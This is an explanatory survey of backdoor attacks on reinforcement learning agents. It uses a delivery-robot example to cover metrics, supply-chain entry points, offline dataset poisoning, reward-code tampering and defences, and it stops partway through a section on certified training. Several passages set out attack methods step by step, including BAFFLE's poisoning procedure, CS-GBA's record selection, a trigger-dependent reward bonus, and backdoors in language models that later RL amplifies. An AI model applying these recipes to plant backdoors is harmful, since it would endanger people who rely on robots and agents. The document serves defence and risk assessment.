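# Backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning systems, from training data to deployment

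## What a backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent is and how it is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Engineers use it to control robots, steer cars, trade shares and fine-tune language models. A backdoor in such an agent is behaviour that an attacker has planted and that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. The trigger may be a patch of pixels, an object by the roadside, a phrase or an opponent's sequence of moves. Without the trigger, the agent works about as well as one with no backdoor, so it tends to pass ordinary tests. Attackers can plant a backdoor through, for example, recorded training data, the simulator, a software library or the memory of the machine that runs the deployed agent.

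In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors in agents that play Atari video games, and presented this as the first training-time attack of its kind on deep reinforcement learning. Much of the later work also uses Atari, so many of the reported percentages come from arcade games and few come from cars or factories.

### Reinforcement learning in one corridor

Suppose a cart has to carry a box along a corridor of four squares, A to D. The loading bay is at D, and an open stairwell lies to the left of C. At each step the cart observes where it is (the state) and picks an action: forward, back, left or right. The environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. An ordinary move earns −1, reaching the bay earns +10 and falling down the stairwell earns −20. The episode ends when the cart reaches the bay or falls. The transition function gives the next state for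 each state and action, and it may involve chance, since the wheels can slip.

The agent's aim is to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a cart that drives straight from A to the bay collects −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. States, actions, transitions, rewards and γ make up a Markov decision process, which most papers on backdoors use to describe their attacks.

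A policy is the function that turns what the agent observes into an action, or into a probability for each action. The value function V(s) is the agent's expected return from state s if it follows its policy. By the Bellman equation, the value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. For the cart that always drives forward, C is worth 10, B is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and A is worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. The function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterward. At C, forward is worth 10 and left is worth −20. A small table can hold the values for a corridor but not for every possible camera image, so deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to represent the policy, the values or both.

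DQN (deep Q-network), one of two training algorithms that recur throughout the experiments, trains a network to estimate Q, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. DQN stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it, so a single record can influence many updates.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains an actor, which picks actions, alongside a critic, which estimates values. It makes actions more likely when they turn out better than the critic's estimate, and limits how much the policy can change in one update. It stores recent experience in a rollout buffer until the next update. In *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vyas (2025) collected 2,560 steps for each update, 80 from each of 32 parallel copies of the environment.

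Both buffers sit between the environment and the update, so anyone who can write to either one can change what the agent learns without directly modifying the policy. An attacker may change the data step by step during an episode (an inner-loop attack) or after the episode ends but before the update (an outer-loop attack).

DQN and PPO normally train online, so the agent gathers its own experience as it learns. In offline training, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and doesn't act until training is over. *CS-GBA* (2026), an attack on offline training, represents this dataset as a list of records (s, a, r, s′), each containing a state, action, reward and next state. In online training, an altered step changes the policy, which then visits different states, so the tampering also affects later data. Vyas points out that this makes poisoning stronger but also easier to notice. An offline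 dataset doesn't change during training, and a defender can inspect it before training begins.

### The formal definition

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, give a compact definition. The attacker chooses a trigger function δ, which takes an ordinary state s and returns the same state with the trigger in it, and a target action a⁺. Tampered training produces a policy π⁺ where honest training would have produced π. The attacker has two aims:

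- Attack success: make π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)), the probability of the target action in a triggered state, as high as possible on average over states.
- Attack stealth: make |V⁺(s) − V(s)|, the gap in value between the backdoored and the honest policy on the original task, as small as possible on average over states.

In the corridor, δ might add a yellow sticker to the camera image, with "left" as the target action. The attack succeeds if the cart turns left whenever it sees the sticker, and it is stealthy if the cart still earns about 6.2 from square A when there is no sticker.

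The proofs in *SleeperNets* assume that triggered states never occur in the normal task, although the attack can still work if they occur rarely. Other attacks, some of them older, don't make this assumption and use in-distribution triggers, which consist of things that occur naturally in the environment.

For images, the trigger function is usually a mask:

s̃ = (1 − m) ∘ s + m ∘ Δ

Here m is a grid of zeros and ones the size of the image, Δ holds the trigger's pixel values, and ∘ multiplies pixel by pixel. The trigger replaces the original pixels where m is 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. Kiourti and colleagues set m to 1 on a 3×3 patch in the upper left corner of the latest frame. Atari agents like those in Vyas's experiments receive four stacked frames of 84×84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and a 3×3 patch on one frame changes nine of them.

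An attacker can also plant the behaviour with little data. In the targeted version of their attack, Kiourti and colleagues stamped the patch on 20,000 of 80 million training states, a poisoning rate of 0.025%, and set the reward in those states to +1 for the target action and −1 for any other. Triggers can also last several time steps. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a paper on defence, distinguishes instant triggers, such as a pixel patch, from sequential ones, such as a particular series of actions over four consecutive steps.

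Kiourti and colleagues define the attacker's aims a little differently. They also include stealth, but their second aim is to make the return as low as possible when the trigger is present, whatever actions the agent takes. Their untargeted attack has no target action and trains the agent to act at random when it sees the patch. The later disagreement over measurement starts with this difference between defining a backdoor by a target action and defining it by a loss of return. They also add a condition that testers should keep: an agent without a backdoor must perform about equally well with and without the trigger. If it does not, the trigger may be lowering performance just by blocking part of what the agent observes.

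### Adversarial examples and ordinary poisoning

An adversarial example is an input with a small change designed to make a network err. The attacker doesn't need to interfere with training, because the change exploits weaknesses that remain even after untampered training. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, place such attacks in the inference phase, when the finished model is running, and data poisoning in the training phase. Most backdoors start as data poisoning, but many poisoning attacks don't plant one. For example, an attacker may corrupt rewards so that the agent learns badly. That agent performs badly all the time, which its owner can see in ordinary test scores.

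To distinguish a backdoor from an adversarial perturbation or ordinary poisoning, evaluators can test a suspect agent and one trained on clean data, each with and without the trigger. A backdoor affects only the suspect agent, and only when the trigger is present. An adversarial perturbation can also reduce the clean agent's performance, while ordinary poisoning reduces the suspect agent's performance even without the trigger.

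Kiourti and colleagues tested clean and backdoored agents on the game Breakout, with and without the patch, and counted how many frames passed before each agent lost a life. The clean agent lasted 613 frames on average without the patch and 723 with it, a difference well within the spread between runs. The three backdoored agents lasted 621 to 741 frames without the patch and 20 to 26 with it. Twenty frames is roughly the time between two hits of the ball, so a backdoored agent shown the patch typically missed the next hit.

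### Why sequences matter

Unlike an image classifier's mistakes, an agent's mistakes change what happens next, and how much they lower its return depends on where they occur. If a sticker at C makes the cart turn left, the cart goes down the stairwell and its return drops from 6.2 to −18.1, although two of its three actions were correct. If the cart sees the sticker for a single step at A, where there is only a wall to the left, it wastes one move and its return is still 4.58. If the attacker had chosen "forward" as the target action, a sticker on every square would produce that action every time without lowering the return.

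*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the first case in a small physical robot on wheels, trained to cross an intersection without hitting another vehicle. When the trigger was in view, the robot took the target action, which was to accelerate, and crashed.

The spacing of triggers also affects how much return falls. In tests of *BAFFLE* (2022), an attack on offline datasets, backdoored agents saw the trigger for about 20 steps in episodes of about 200. Return fell by 47.4% when those steps were consecutive, but by 20.1% when the trigger appeared every tenth step. With that spacing, nine steps without the trigger follow each bad action, and the agent can often recover during them.

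### Three measures

Most evaluations report some version of three numbers. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, define them in roughly this way:

- Clean return: the backdoored agent's return without the trigger, relative to that of an honest agent. They call it clean data accuracy.
- Return drop: how much return the agent loses when the trigger appears. They call it the attack effectiveness rate.
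- Attack success rate: the share of actions in triggered episodes that are the target action.

Suppose a suspect agent plays a game with scores from −21 to 21, the range in Pong. An agent with no backdoor averages 21. The suspect agent averages 20 without the trigger and −15 with it. When the trigger is in view, it takes the target action 300 times in 1,000 actions.

Its clean return is 20/21, or 95%. Its return drop is 20 − (−15) = 35 points, which is 175% when divided by its score of 20 but 85% when divided by the 41 points it could have lost. Papers do not always state which divisor they use. Vyas and colleagues report drops of exactly 100% for three attacks on Pong, presumably because the figures were scaled or capped.

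The attack success rate is 30%, but that figure also needs a baseline. If an agent without the backdoor takes the same action 18% of the time, the backdoor accounts for only 12 of the 30 percentage points. Kiourti and colleagues made this comparison, but it is easy to leave out.

Attack success is harder to measure when actions are continuous, such as steering angles or motor forces, because an agent will almost never hit the exact target value. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues measure the distance between the agent's action and the target, and their attack treats any action within a set threshold as compliance. *TrojanTO* (2025) reports that success rates varied considerably with the target action, so it tests each attack on several kinds of target. Earlier studies had often used one fixed target at the edge of the allowed range.

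### Which measure counts

Vyas argues that return drop is a more informative measure of a backdoor than attack success rate, which he reported only after a reviewer asked for it. He says success rate comes from classification, where a wrong label is itself the harm. An agent does harm through the consequences of its actions, and a driving policy may cause harm by obeying its trigger just once. He also argues that an agent that repeats the same action whenever the trigger appears leaves an obvious pattern for investigators, so a careful attacker might prefer a low success rate with a large return drop.

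The figures in his joint paper with Caron and others seem to support his view. The table shows four attacks on Space Invaders, each measured over 150 episodes. TrojDRL and BadRL tamper with training, TrojanentRL corrupts the rollout buffer, and InfrectroRL edits the weights of a trained policy.

| Attack | Clean return | Return drop | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 95.5% | 72.6% | 26.8% |
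| BadRL | 78.7% | 95.7% | 99.8% |
| TrojanentRL | 98.0% | 77.9% | 23.5% |
| InfrectroRL | 100.0% | 73.4% | 100.0% |

Of the four attacks, TrojanentRL has the lowest success rate but does more damage than InfrectroRL, which has the highest, so ranking them by success rate alone would not rank them correctly by harm.

The low success rates deserve some suspicion, though. For TrojDRL on Breakout, Vyas and colleagues report 26.9%, while Rathbun, Amato and Oprea found 99.8% for a weaker variant of the same attack on the same game. The training set-ups and counting methods differed. Rathbun's team recorded a normal episode, then stamped the trigger on every frame and computed the probability of the target action, so the agent's responses to the trigger never affected what it saw next. Vyas's thesis divides target actions by all actions in a triggered episode, which would lower the rate if the trigger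 was visible for only part of it. Some of the apparent gap between how often the agent takes the target action and how much its performance drops may therefore come from the denominator. Success rates from different papers are comparable only if the protocols match.

Other researchers still use success rate as the main measure. *TooBadRL* (2025) judges an attack by whether it achieves a high success rate without reducing normal performance. *UNIDOOR* (2025) ranks attacks by a combined score and analyses the damage to the agent's task separately. Focusing on success rate is reasonable because return only reflects harm that the designer included in the reward. An attacker who can make a trading agent buy at a chosen moment may make a large profit while the agent's return barely changes, so the backdoor would show up in the success rate but not in the drop in return.

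Vyas's argument for return drop is stronger when an attack is meant to wreck the task, and success rate is not even defined for untargeted attacks. But return drop is an average, so it can understate rare, severe failures, as his driving example also shows. If the sticker sends the corridor cart down the stairwell in one out of a hundred triggered episodes and has no effect in the rest, the cart's mean return falls from 6.2 to about 5.96, a drop of 4%. A tester looking for that kind of backdoor has to examine the worst episodes as well as the mean.

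## Listing the entry points and what each demands of an attacker

The measures above need a finished policy to test. A team can start much earlier by listing everything its project takes from others, because someone else could have planted a backdoor in any of those items.

Suppose a small company is building a robot that delivers parcels along pavements. Its engineers start from a downloaded navigation policy and train it on rented servers, using a public simulator and a public PPO library. They write the reward function themselves, and the finished policy runs on a computer inside the robot.

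### The stages of the pipeline

Vyas and colleagues describe the building of an agent as a pipeline. They adapted it from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of industry guidelines for protecting software from tampering on its way from the programmer to the user. The pipeline runs as follows:

- Source: public sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers find code and pretrained policies.
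- Components: the libraries, environment wrappers and configuration files that complete the training software.
- Entity: whoever assembles and manages the code, which may be the team itself, an anonymous contributor or a paid training service.
- Build: the training run, which produces the policy's weights.
- Packaging: the step that compresses the weights and their description into a versioned file.
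- Deployment environment: the simulated or real setting in which the team validates the policy and then uses it.

The robot team can go through these stages and write down what it finds:

- The simulator, including the pedestrians and cyclists that come with it. Some of these are trained policies from other developers.
- The PPO library, its rollout buffer and every further library that it installs.
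- The downloaded policy, with its configuration file and the account that published it.
- The rented servers, which run the training and store the intermediate copies of the policy.
- The robot's onboard computer and any other software that runs on it.

The team should list each item's publisher and exact version as well as its name. Vyas observes that practitioners often choose a repository by its name, readme file and sometimes its number of stars, and an attacker can publish an altered policy under a nearly identical name.

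The list has no recorded driving data, because the robot learns from its own experience in the simulator. If the team later buys driving logs from another firm, the logs need their own line in the list. A team that works from the pipeline could overlook them, since the pipeline has no stage for data. Other classifications do include data. *TrojanTO* sorts attacks by whether they happen before, during or after training, and puts poisoned datasets in the first group. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a study of agents built on language models, covers poisoned data, a backdoored base model and a poisoned environment.

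The early version of SLSA that Vyas and colleagues cite, *Threats and mitigations*, does not cover producers who deliberately publish bad code. Its measures can help confirm that a simulator is the one its developer released, but not that the developer is honest. It also doesn't directly address packages with misleadingly similar names. Version 1.2 has since updated the list of threats and added guidance on securing source code.

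### The earliest compromised stage

Vyas and colleagues classify an attack by the earliest stage it compromises. Suppose someone alters the PPO library in March, the robot team trains with it in May, and a robot drives into the road in September. The entry point is the library, although the backdoor formed during training and caused harm on the street.

The rule matters most for repairs. If the team blames the training run and retrains with the same library, the new policy will have the backdoor too. Vyas and colleagues therefore argue that their attack on the rollout buffer survives any defence that retrains the policy with the compromised code. Their argument follows from the attack's design, but they did not test the attack against those defences.

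A backdoor can also grow stronger during a stage that nobody tampered with. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), the attacker poisons the data used for a language model's supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning then amplifies the backdoor, although the attacker has no direct access to that stage's data, rewards or training loop. An investigator examining only the reinforcement learning run would find no tampering. The robot team also continues training a model that someone else made, so it has to look further back than its own training logs.

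Under SLSA, each dependency has its own supply chain, open to the same threats, so the PPO library's maintainers may themselves have installed a bad package. A small team can't trace every chain to its beginning, but it can at least identify and stop using the item through which a backdoor entered its own project.

### Access needed to plant a backdoor

The table below shows what an attacker must reach to plant a backdoor at each entry point. It draws on the requirements of individual attacks and on the access tables from Vyas and colleagues, Vyas's thesis, and *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), which plants a backdoor through an opponent that the agent trains against. "Read" means the attacker must see something, "write" means the attacker must change it, and a dash means the attack doesn't need it. "Own" means the attacker needs only what belongs to the supplied item.

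| Entry point | Observations | Rewards | Actions | Code | Weights | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded dataset | write | write | write | – | – | – |
| Simulator | write | – | read, replace | own | – | – |
| Training partner | own | own | own | own | – | – |
| Library | write | write | write | write | – | – |
| Training run, during an episode | write | write | write in some versions | disputed | – | – |
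| Training run, after an episode | read, write | read, write | write in some versions | run malware | – | read, write |
| Hired training service | write | write | write | write | write | write |
| Published policy or world model | – | – | – | – | read, write | – |
| Memory of the deployed machine | read samples | – | – | – | read | alter |

A world model is a network that predicts the result of each action, so that an agent can plan or practise without the real environment. It belongs to the second-last group of suppliers' products.

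The simulator's row has no entry under rewards because common simulators don't calculate them. Rathbun and colleagues point out that MuJoCo and PyBullet, two simulators popular in robotics, receive actions and return states, while the user's own code calculates the reward. The robot team works this way too. A dishonest simulator developer could change what the robot observes and which action the simulator carries out, but could not see or set the reward. Earlier attacks relied on rewards, so Rathbun and colleagues had to design one that works without them.

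The disputed cell concerns attacks that alter training step by step. Vyas writes that all earlier attacks need access to the training code, but in the same chapter he describes an attacker who tampers only with the states and rewards that come from the environment while the victim trains locally. This is the weaker of two attackers proposed by Kiourti and colleagues. The stronger is an outside provider, such as a cloud platform, that runs the training and can also change actions. The company that rents servers to the robot team could be in this stronger position, as could anyone who breaks into those servers.

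### How low is "low privilege"?

Recent papers often stress how little access their attacker needs, but they measure access differently, so an attack can demand little by one standard and a lot by another. Rathbun and colleagues emphasise that their attacker neither reads nor writes rewards. Liu and colleagues emphasise that theirs affects the victim only through legitimate moves. Vyas and colleagues look at access to the victim's training code and data.

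InfrectroRL, the attack that edits a trained policy's weights, requires read and write access to those weights but no training, validation or test data. Anyone can download a public policy and alter the copy, so for the robot team's starting policy the hard part would be getting the team to install the altered version. The team's own finished policy is not public, so an attacker would have to be an insider or break into the place where the team stores it. *TrojanTO* modifies a trained model too, but its attacker also needs a small set of recorded trajectories.

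Vyas and colleagues rate the library attack as needing much lower privileges because the attacker never touches the victim's own code. That rating reflects how the attacker gets in, and little of what the attacker can do afterward. Once installed, the malicious library runs inside the training process. Their access table lists it as changing states, actions and rewards, whereas SleeperNets, which they classify as a full training-time attack, changes only states and rewards.

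Vyas also describes his attack on the memory of a deployed machine as among the lowest-privilege threats in this literature, because it needs no access to training. But the attacker must know the policy's full architecture and weights and have some sample data. The attacker would normally also need to run a program on the machine that holds the policy. This is hard for an outsider if the robot's onboard computer runs only the team's software, but would be easier on a server that several customers share.

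Elsewhere, Vyas and his co-authors call direct manipulation of a computer's memory an unrealistic requirement of earlier attacks, yet this attack also changes memory. The methods differ, because malware needs permission to write to the memory it changes, while Vyas's attack relies on Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory. However, he only simulated the bit flips, so his experiments don't show how hard the attack would be on a working robot.

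Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker with the access that earlier papers assume would not need a backdoor. Their argument is convincing if the attacker already controls the deployed robot, but less so if the attacker breaks into the training servers and may never get near the robots. A backdoor would let that attacker influence every robot that uses the policy.

Their own attack also requires the malicious opponent to track its cumulative reward and switch between behaviours, which the access table doesn't show. An ordinary neural network can't quite do this on its own. If the robot team accepted simulated cyclists only as plain network weights and ran them with its own code, the published version of the attack would not work as designed.

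Attacks on language models also depend on certain conditions. The attacker in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* has no direct access to the reinforcement learning run, but the attack assumes that the training environment allows outgoing network connections and that the victim trains on a public dataset. The fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data must also partly overlap. In *Malice in Agentland*, the attacker doesn't need the model's weights or gradients, but must understand how the agent receives observations and which actions the environment accepts.

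Even an attacker with full control of a downloaded policy can still fail to implant a working backdoor. *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested four attacks in two situations. In the first, the attacker tampered with the original training. In the second, the attacker downloaded a finished agent, trained a backdoor into it and republished it. The attack success rate on robotic tasks in the second situation was only 17.8% when the agents used none of the techniques under study for keeping a network able to learn.

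### Access needed to show the trigger

Ma and colleagues divide a backdoor attack into injection, which happens during training, and activation, which happens after deployment. The attacker needs separate access for activation, and how much depends mainly on the form of the trigger.

The patch that Kiourti and colleagues used is fixed in one corner of the image. An attacker would have to alter the delivery robot's camera feed or mark its lens to reproduce this, because a sticker on a wall would move across the image as the robot drove past. *TrojanTO* also assumes that the attacker can manipulate the agent's observations after deployment. This is a substantial requirement for an attack whose main advantage is that the attacker doesn't have to be involved in the original training.

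Other triggers require much less access. In BackdooRL, an earlier attack on competitive games, the attacker has full control over training but activates the backdoor by making certain moves against the agent. The attack by Liu and colleagues needs little access during either training or deployment. Its usual trigger is an opponent that does nothing for four consecutive steps, and any opponent who knows about the backdoor can use it.

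The person who plants a backdoor therefore need not be the one who uses it, and need not keep any access after planting it. In *When the World Lies* (2026), a study of backdoored world models, the attacker controls only the model's weights and loses access to them on release. If the delivery robot had a backdoor that responded to an object or a way of walking, anyone on the pavement who knew the trigger could set it off, even if the camera feed were secure. An in-distribution trigger might even appear by chance.

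For each item in its inventory, the robot team can list separately who could plant a backdoor there and who could later show the robot a trigger. The first list will usually be short, made up of suppliers and people with access to the servers, but the second may include every passer-by.

### Evidence from outside research

Attackers have already used several of these routes against ordinary software. Vyas describes a December 2022 case involving PyTorch, a library many reinforcement learning projects depend on. Someone uploaded a malicious package to Python's public package index under the name torchtriton, the same name as one of PyTorch's internal dependencies. Computers that installed PyTorch's nightly versions fetched the malicious package, which collected login keys and other private files.

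In another of his cases, from March 2024, developers discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression library. A contributor had spent a long time earning the project's trust, then hid malicious code in its build process. The code activated only under specific conditions. SLSA lists other incidents, including the attack on the software company SolarWinds, in which an attacker compromised the build platform and inserted malicious behaviour into each build. For the robot team, the closest equivalent to that attack would be tampering with its rented servers.

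These incidents show that attackers can get malicious code into trusted software, which would be enough for some of the attacks in the table, but none of them involved a backdoor in a reinforcement learning policy. Liu and colleagues also cite an audit that found exploitable security vulnerabilities in more than 40% of externally sourced models. A vulnerability isn't necessarily a backdoor, so we can't tell from this figure how many of the models had backdoors.

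In all the attacks on reinforcement learning described here, researchers experimented on agents they controlled. The attack closest to practical use made a wheeled robot crash at a laboratory intersection. Rathbun and colleagues present it as the first backdoor of this kind to carry over from a simulator to robot hardware.

A lack of known incidents would be weak evidence of safety, because the owner of a backdoored policy could easily mistake a triggered crash for a normal failure. The robot team has no incident rate to calculate its risk from, so it has to prioritize entry points by how easily someone could reach each one and how much harm could follow. The library and the downloaded policy deserve early attention, because a stranger could tamper with either before it reaches the team. The onboard memory can probably wait, as long as nobody else can run software on the robot.

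## Checking recorded data and reward definitions before training

Suppose the parcel-robot team buys two million records of pavement driving pooled from several delivery firms and trains a policy on them offline, before any robot moves. Teams train offline when trial and error would be slow or dangerous.

Offline training also suits an attacker who can only contribute data. If a false record makes a bad action look good, an online agent will eventually try that action and receive the real reward, but an offline agent can't try it. In the corridor, an accurate record might show the cart at C driving forward, earning +10 and arriving at the bay. An attacker could add a yellow sticker to the image, change "forward" to "left" and keep the +10. Enough records like this would push the estimated value of turning left at the sticker towards 10. The real value is −20, but nothing in the dataset contradicts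 the false estimate.

### How BAFFLE poisons a dataset

*BAFFLE* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2024) automates this kind of forgery. The attacker can alter and publish a dataset but needs no access to the environment or the training run.

The hardest part is finding actions that do real harm. Lowering the reward of good actions when the trigger is present only teaches the agent to avoid those actions, and whatever it does instead may be harmless. Copying low-reward actions from the dataset doesn't work well either, because a reasonable policy usually collected the data and even its worst moves may be tolerable. The attack therefore goes as follows:

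1. Train a weak agent on the dataset with the objective reversed, so that it minimises its return. The dataset already covers many situations, so the agent learns how to fail in each of them. An online agent with this objective would fall over at once and see little else.
2. Pick records at random and run the weak agent on each state to get a bad action.
3. Write the trigger into the state. For walking robots, the trigger sets three velocity readings to their median values. For a car, it is a white patch of 4×4 pixels in a 48×48 image.
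4. Replace the recorded action with the bad one, and the reward with a value higher than 75% of the rewards in the dataset. Many very high rewards would look suspicious.

The altered records take the place of the originals, so the dataset keeps its size.

The experiments used three simulated robots (Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2D) and a simulated car that has to stay in its lane. With 10% of the training data poisoned, return without the trigger fell by an average of 3.4% across nine offline algorithms. Twenty consecutive steps with the trigger cut the robots' returns by 63.2%, 53.9% and 64.7%. When the trigger appeared every twentieth step, untampered agents lost only 3.3% of their return, while poisoned agents lost 27.4%.

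*BAFFLE* concludes that none of the nine algorithms is immune, but the driving results support this less strongly than the average suggests. Five of the nine poisoned agents could barely drive even without the trigger, scoring below 50 when the best untampered agent scored 440. Three drove well without it. When the trigger appeared for 20 steps, two of these lost about half their score, but the third, trained with an algorithm called IQL, fell only from 420 to 379.

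### Fewer records, chosen more carefully

*CS-GBA* halves the poisoning rate to 5% by choosing which records to alter. The attacker first trains a Q-network on the clean dataset, then calculates the temporal-difference (TD) error of every record:

TD error = |r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)|

The temporal-difference error is the gap between the network's estimate of an action's value and the estimate implied by the recorded reward and next state. Suppose the network estimates that driving forward from B is worth 5, and a record shows a reward of −1 and arrival at C, which is worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error is |−1 + 0.9 × 10 − 5| = 3. The attacker alters the 5% of records with the largest errors, because these have the most influence on what the agent learns.

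The trigger is also subtler. The attacker picks a sensor reading that normally rises and falls with others, sets it to its 95th percentile and leaves the others unchanged. Each reading is plausible by itself, but the combination is rare.

To find a bad action, the attacker starts from the recorded one and takes a few small steps in the direction that lowers its estimated value:

ã ← a − η∇ₐQ(s̃, a)

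Here s̃ is the triggered state, η is the step size, and the new action must stay within the allowed range. The new action is harmful but resembles actions in the dataset, which matters against conservative algorithms because they avoid actions with little evidence in the data. CQL (conservative Q-learning) lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar actions, BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) keeps the policy close to actions in the data, and IQL (implicit Q-learning) avoids estimating the value of unseen actions. All three protect against gaps in clean data, but a poisoned record fills such a gap with false evidence.

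The table shows average returns from the *CS-GBA* experiments, without the trigger and with it at every tenth step. *BAFFLE* used a poisoning rate of 10%, and *CS-GBA* used 5%.

| Task | Algorithm | *BAFFLE*, clean | *BAFFLE*, triggered | *CS-GBA*, clean | *CS-GBA*, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | CQL | 3,402 | 1,336 | 3,430 | 452 |
| Walker2D | IQL | 1,227 | 511 | 1,429 | 141 |
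| Walker2D | BCQ | 2,052 | 1,081 | 2,035 | 372 |
| Half-Cheetah | CQL | 4,695 | 2,944 | 4,726 | 2,873 |
| Half-Cheetah | IQL | 4,641 | 3,367 | 4,672 | 2,395 |
| Half-Cheetah | BCQ | 4,591 | 3,569 | 4,607 | 3,288 |
| Hopper | CQL | 951 | 29 | 1,941 | 33 |
| Hopper | IQL | 1,006 | 37 | 1,057 | 35 |
| Hopper | BCQ | 2,157 | 2,043 | 2,174 | 1,139 |

The newer attack does much more damage on Walker2D while altering half as many records. On Hopper with CQL, the older attack also ruins the clean return, so ordinary testing would expose it. Much of the newer attack's gain comes from how it selects records to alter. When 5% of records were chosen at random instead, the triggered return for CQL on Walker2D was 2,972, compared with 452 using the attack's selection method.

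CS-GBA's advantage depends heavily on how often the trigger appears. When it appeared every twentieth step, the same agent still earned 3,166, a drop of only 8%. The BAFFLE baseline also looks weak in places. In the original *BAFFLE* experiments, 20 consecutive triggered steps cut CQL's return on Half-Cheetah from 4,700 to 1,710. In the *CS-GBA* comparison, the same schedule cut it from 4,695 to only 4,576 with BAFFLE and 4,371 with CS-GBA. The *CS-GBA* paper doesn't explain the difference, so its claim that CS-GBA is the stronger attack is safest for Walker2D.

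### A bonus hidden in the reward code

The reward definition is a separate entry point, because someone can tamper with it while every recorded state and action stays honest. The robot team writes its own reward function, but an employee could alter it, or an engineer could copy part of it from a malicious example. The simplest change would be a bonus b that depends on the trigger:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + b if s contains the trigger and a is the target action; otherwise r′(s, a) = r(s, a)

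At C in the corridor, driving forward is worth 30 more than turning left, so a bonus of more than 30 for turning left at a yellow sticker would make the fall the better choice. At A, where turning left only wastes a move, a bonus above 1.62 would be enough. More harmful target actions therefore need larger, more conspicuous bonuses.

An attacker who can change only the reward code can't add a trigger, such as a sticker in front of the camera, to the agent's observations. The attacker needs either an in-distribution trigger that appears during training or another way to add one. With a fixed dataset, a reward bonus for taking the target action when the trigger is present has no effect unless some records already contain both.

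No published experiment appears to have an attacker change only the reward code and leave the training to the victim. *BAFFLE* and *CS-GBA* overwrite recorded rewards, along with states and actions. *TooBadRL* uses almost the same rule as the one above, replacing the reward with a large positive one when the trigger and the target action coincide, but it changes live rewards during online training and also tampers with observations and actions. The closest demonstration is *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (Yang, Iyer and colleagues, 2019), which trained an agent with a memory to cross a grid and switched the reward to the attacker's own once a trigger had appeared. Showing the trigger for a single step was then enough to send the agent to the attacker's destination instead of the user's. However, the attacker ran the whole training process in that experiment.

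A tampered reward function could also distort later tests. If the team scores its finished cart with the same code and the bonus is 31, a fall down the stairwell at the sticker counts as +11, and the return appears to rise when the trigger is present. The team should therefore evaluate the policy with a second reward function, written by someone else, and compare the two functions on the same records. It can also limit the reward code's inputs, because a function that receives only position and collisions can't add a bonus for a sticker in the camera image.

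### Tracing and screening the records

*BAFFLE* recommends that dataset owners publish a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Buyers can then confirm that they have the version the owner released. Like the SLSA measures, a hash can't show that the data were free of poisoning before release, so the robot team also needs to know which firm supplied each batch.

Such records help the team remove a suspect supplier's data, but an attacker can also exploit them. *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a contributor who uploads two batches with the same trigger. The first batch links the trigger to bad actions and the second links it to good ones, both with high rewards, so they largely cancel out during training. The contributor then requests deletion of the second batch. In six combinations of task and algorithm, the trigger lowered return by 10.1% on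 average before the deletion, and by a further 23.4 percentage points after the provider retrained without that batch. Deleting the same number of clean trajectories had much less effect.

The attack works only if the provider can identify the batches and agrees to delete one while keeping the other. Deleting all of a contributor's data whenever they ask for a deletion would block the attack. Wang and colleagues suggest testing the policy just before and after each deletion, but they haven't tried this or any other defence.

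Screening for outliers has had mixed results. *BAFFLE* tested activation clustering, which needs a network already trained on the suspect data. The tester feeds records through the network, sorts the internal activations into two groups and flags a group that contains less than 35% of the total. On the three robots, only 5% to 19% of the flagged records were poisoned. If a tenth of the screened records were poisoned, picking at random would do about as well. On the driving task, the result depended on the training algorithm. With CQL the method found every poisoned record and raised no false alarms, but with BCQ it found none, so a single clean result is weak evidence that the data has not been poisoned.

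Simpler checks might work better against the attacks as published. Both attacks write the same reward into every altered record, and the robot triggers use fixed values. Continuous sensor readings rarely repeat to the last digit, so a value shared by 5% of the records should stand out. An attacker could evade this check by varying the numbers slightly, since random noise hardly weakened the triggers in the *BAFFLE* experiments.

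The team can also check whether the data are consistent, which is harder for an attacker to fake. If the records contain enough information, the team can recalculate each reward with its own reward function. It can also compare each state with the "next state" in the previous record. *CS-GBA* adds the trigger to the state (s) but not to the next state (s′), so in an ordered log the altered state would not match the next state in the record before it. Neither paper tests checks of this kind.

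Some attacks leave fewer signs in the recorded data. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) targets agents trained to copy a demonstrator. The attacker selects records in which the demonstrator already took the target action and adds a patch of pixels to the image. Every recorded action is genuine, and this type of training uses no rewards that could be checked. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger is a pattern of movement by several vehicles. Smoothing the recorded trajectories before training helped somewhat, mainly when the target action was sudden braking.

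### Training with a certificate

Certified training proves a limit on the damage that any change to a given number of records could do, without trying to find the altered records. *COPA* (2022) was an early method of this kind for offline reinforcement learning, but it works only with discrete actions and deterministic environments.

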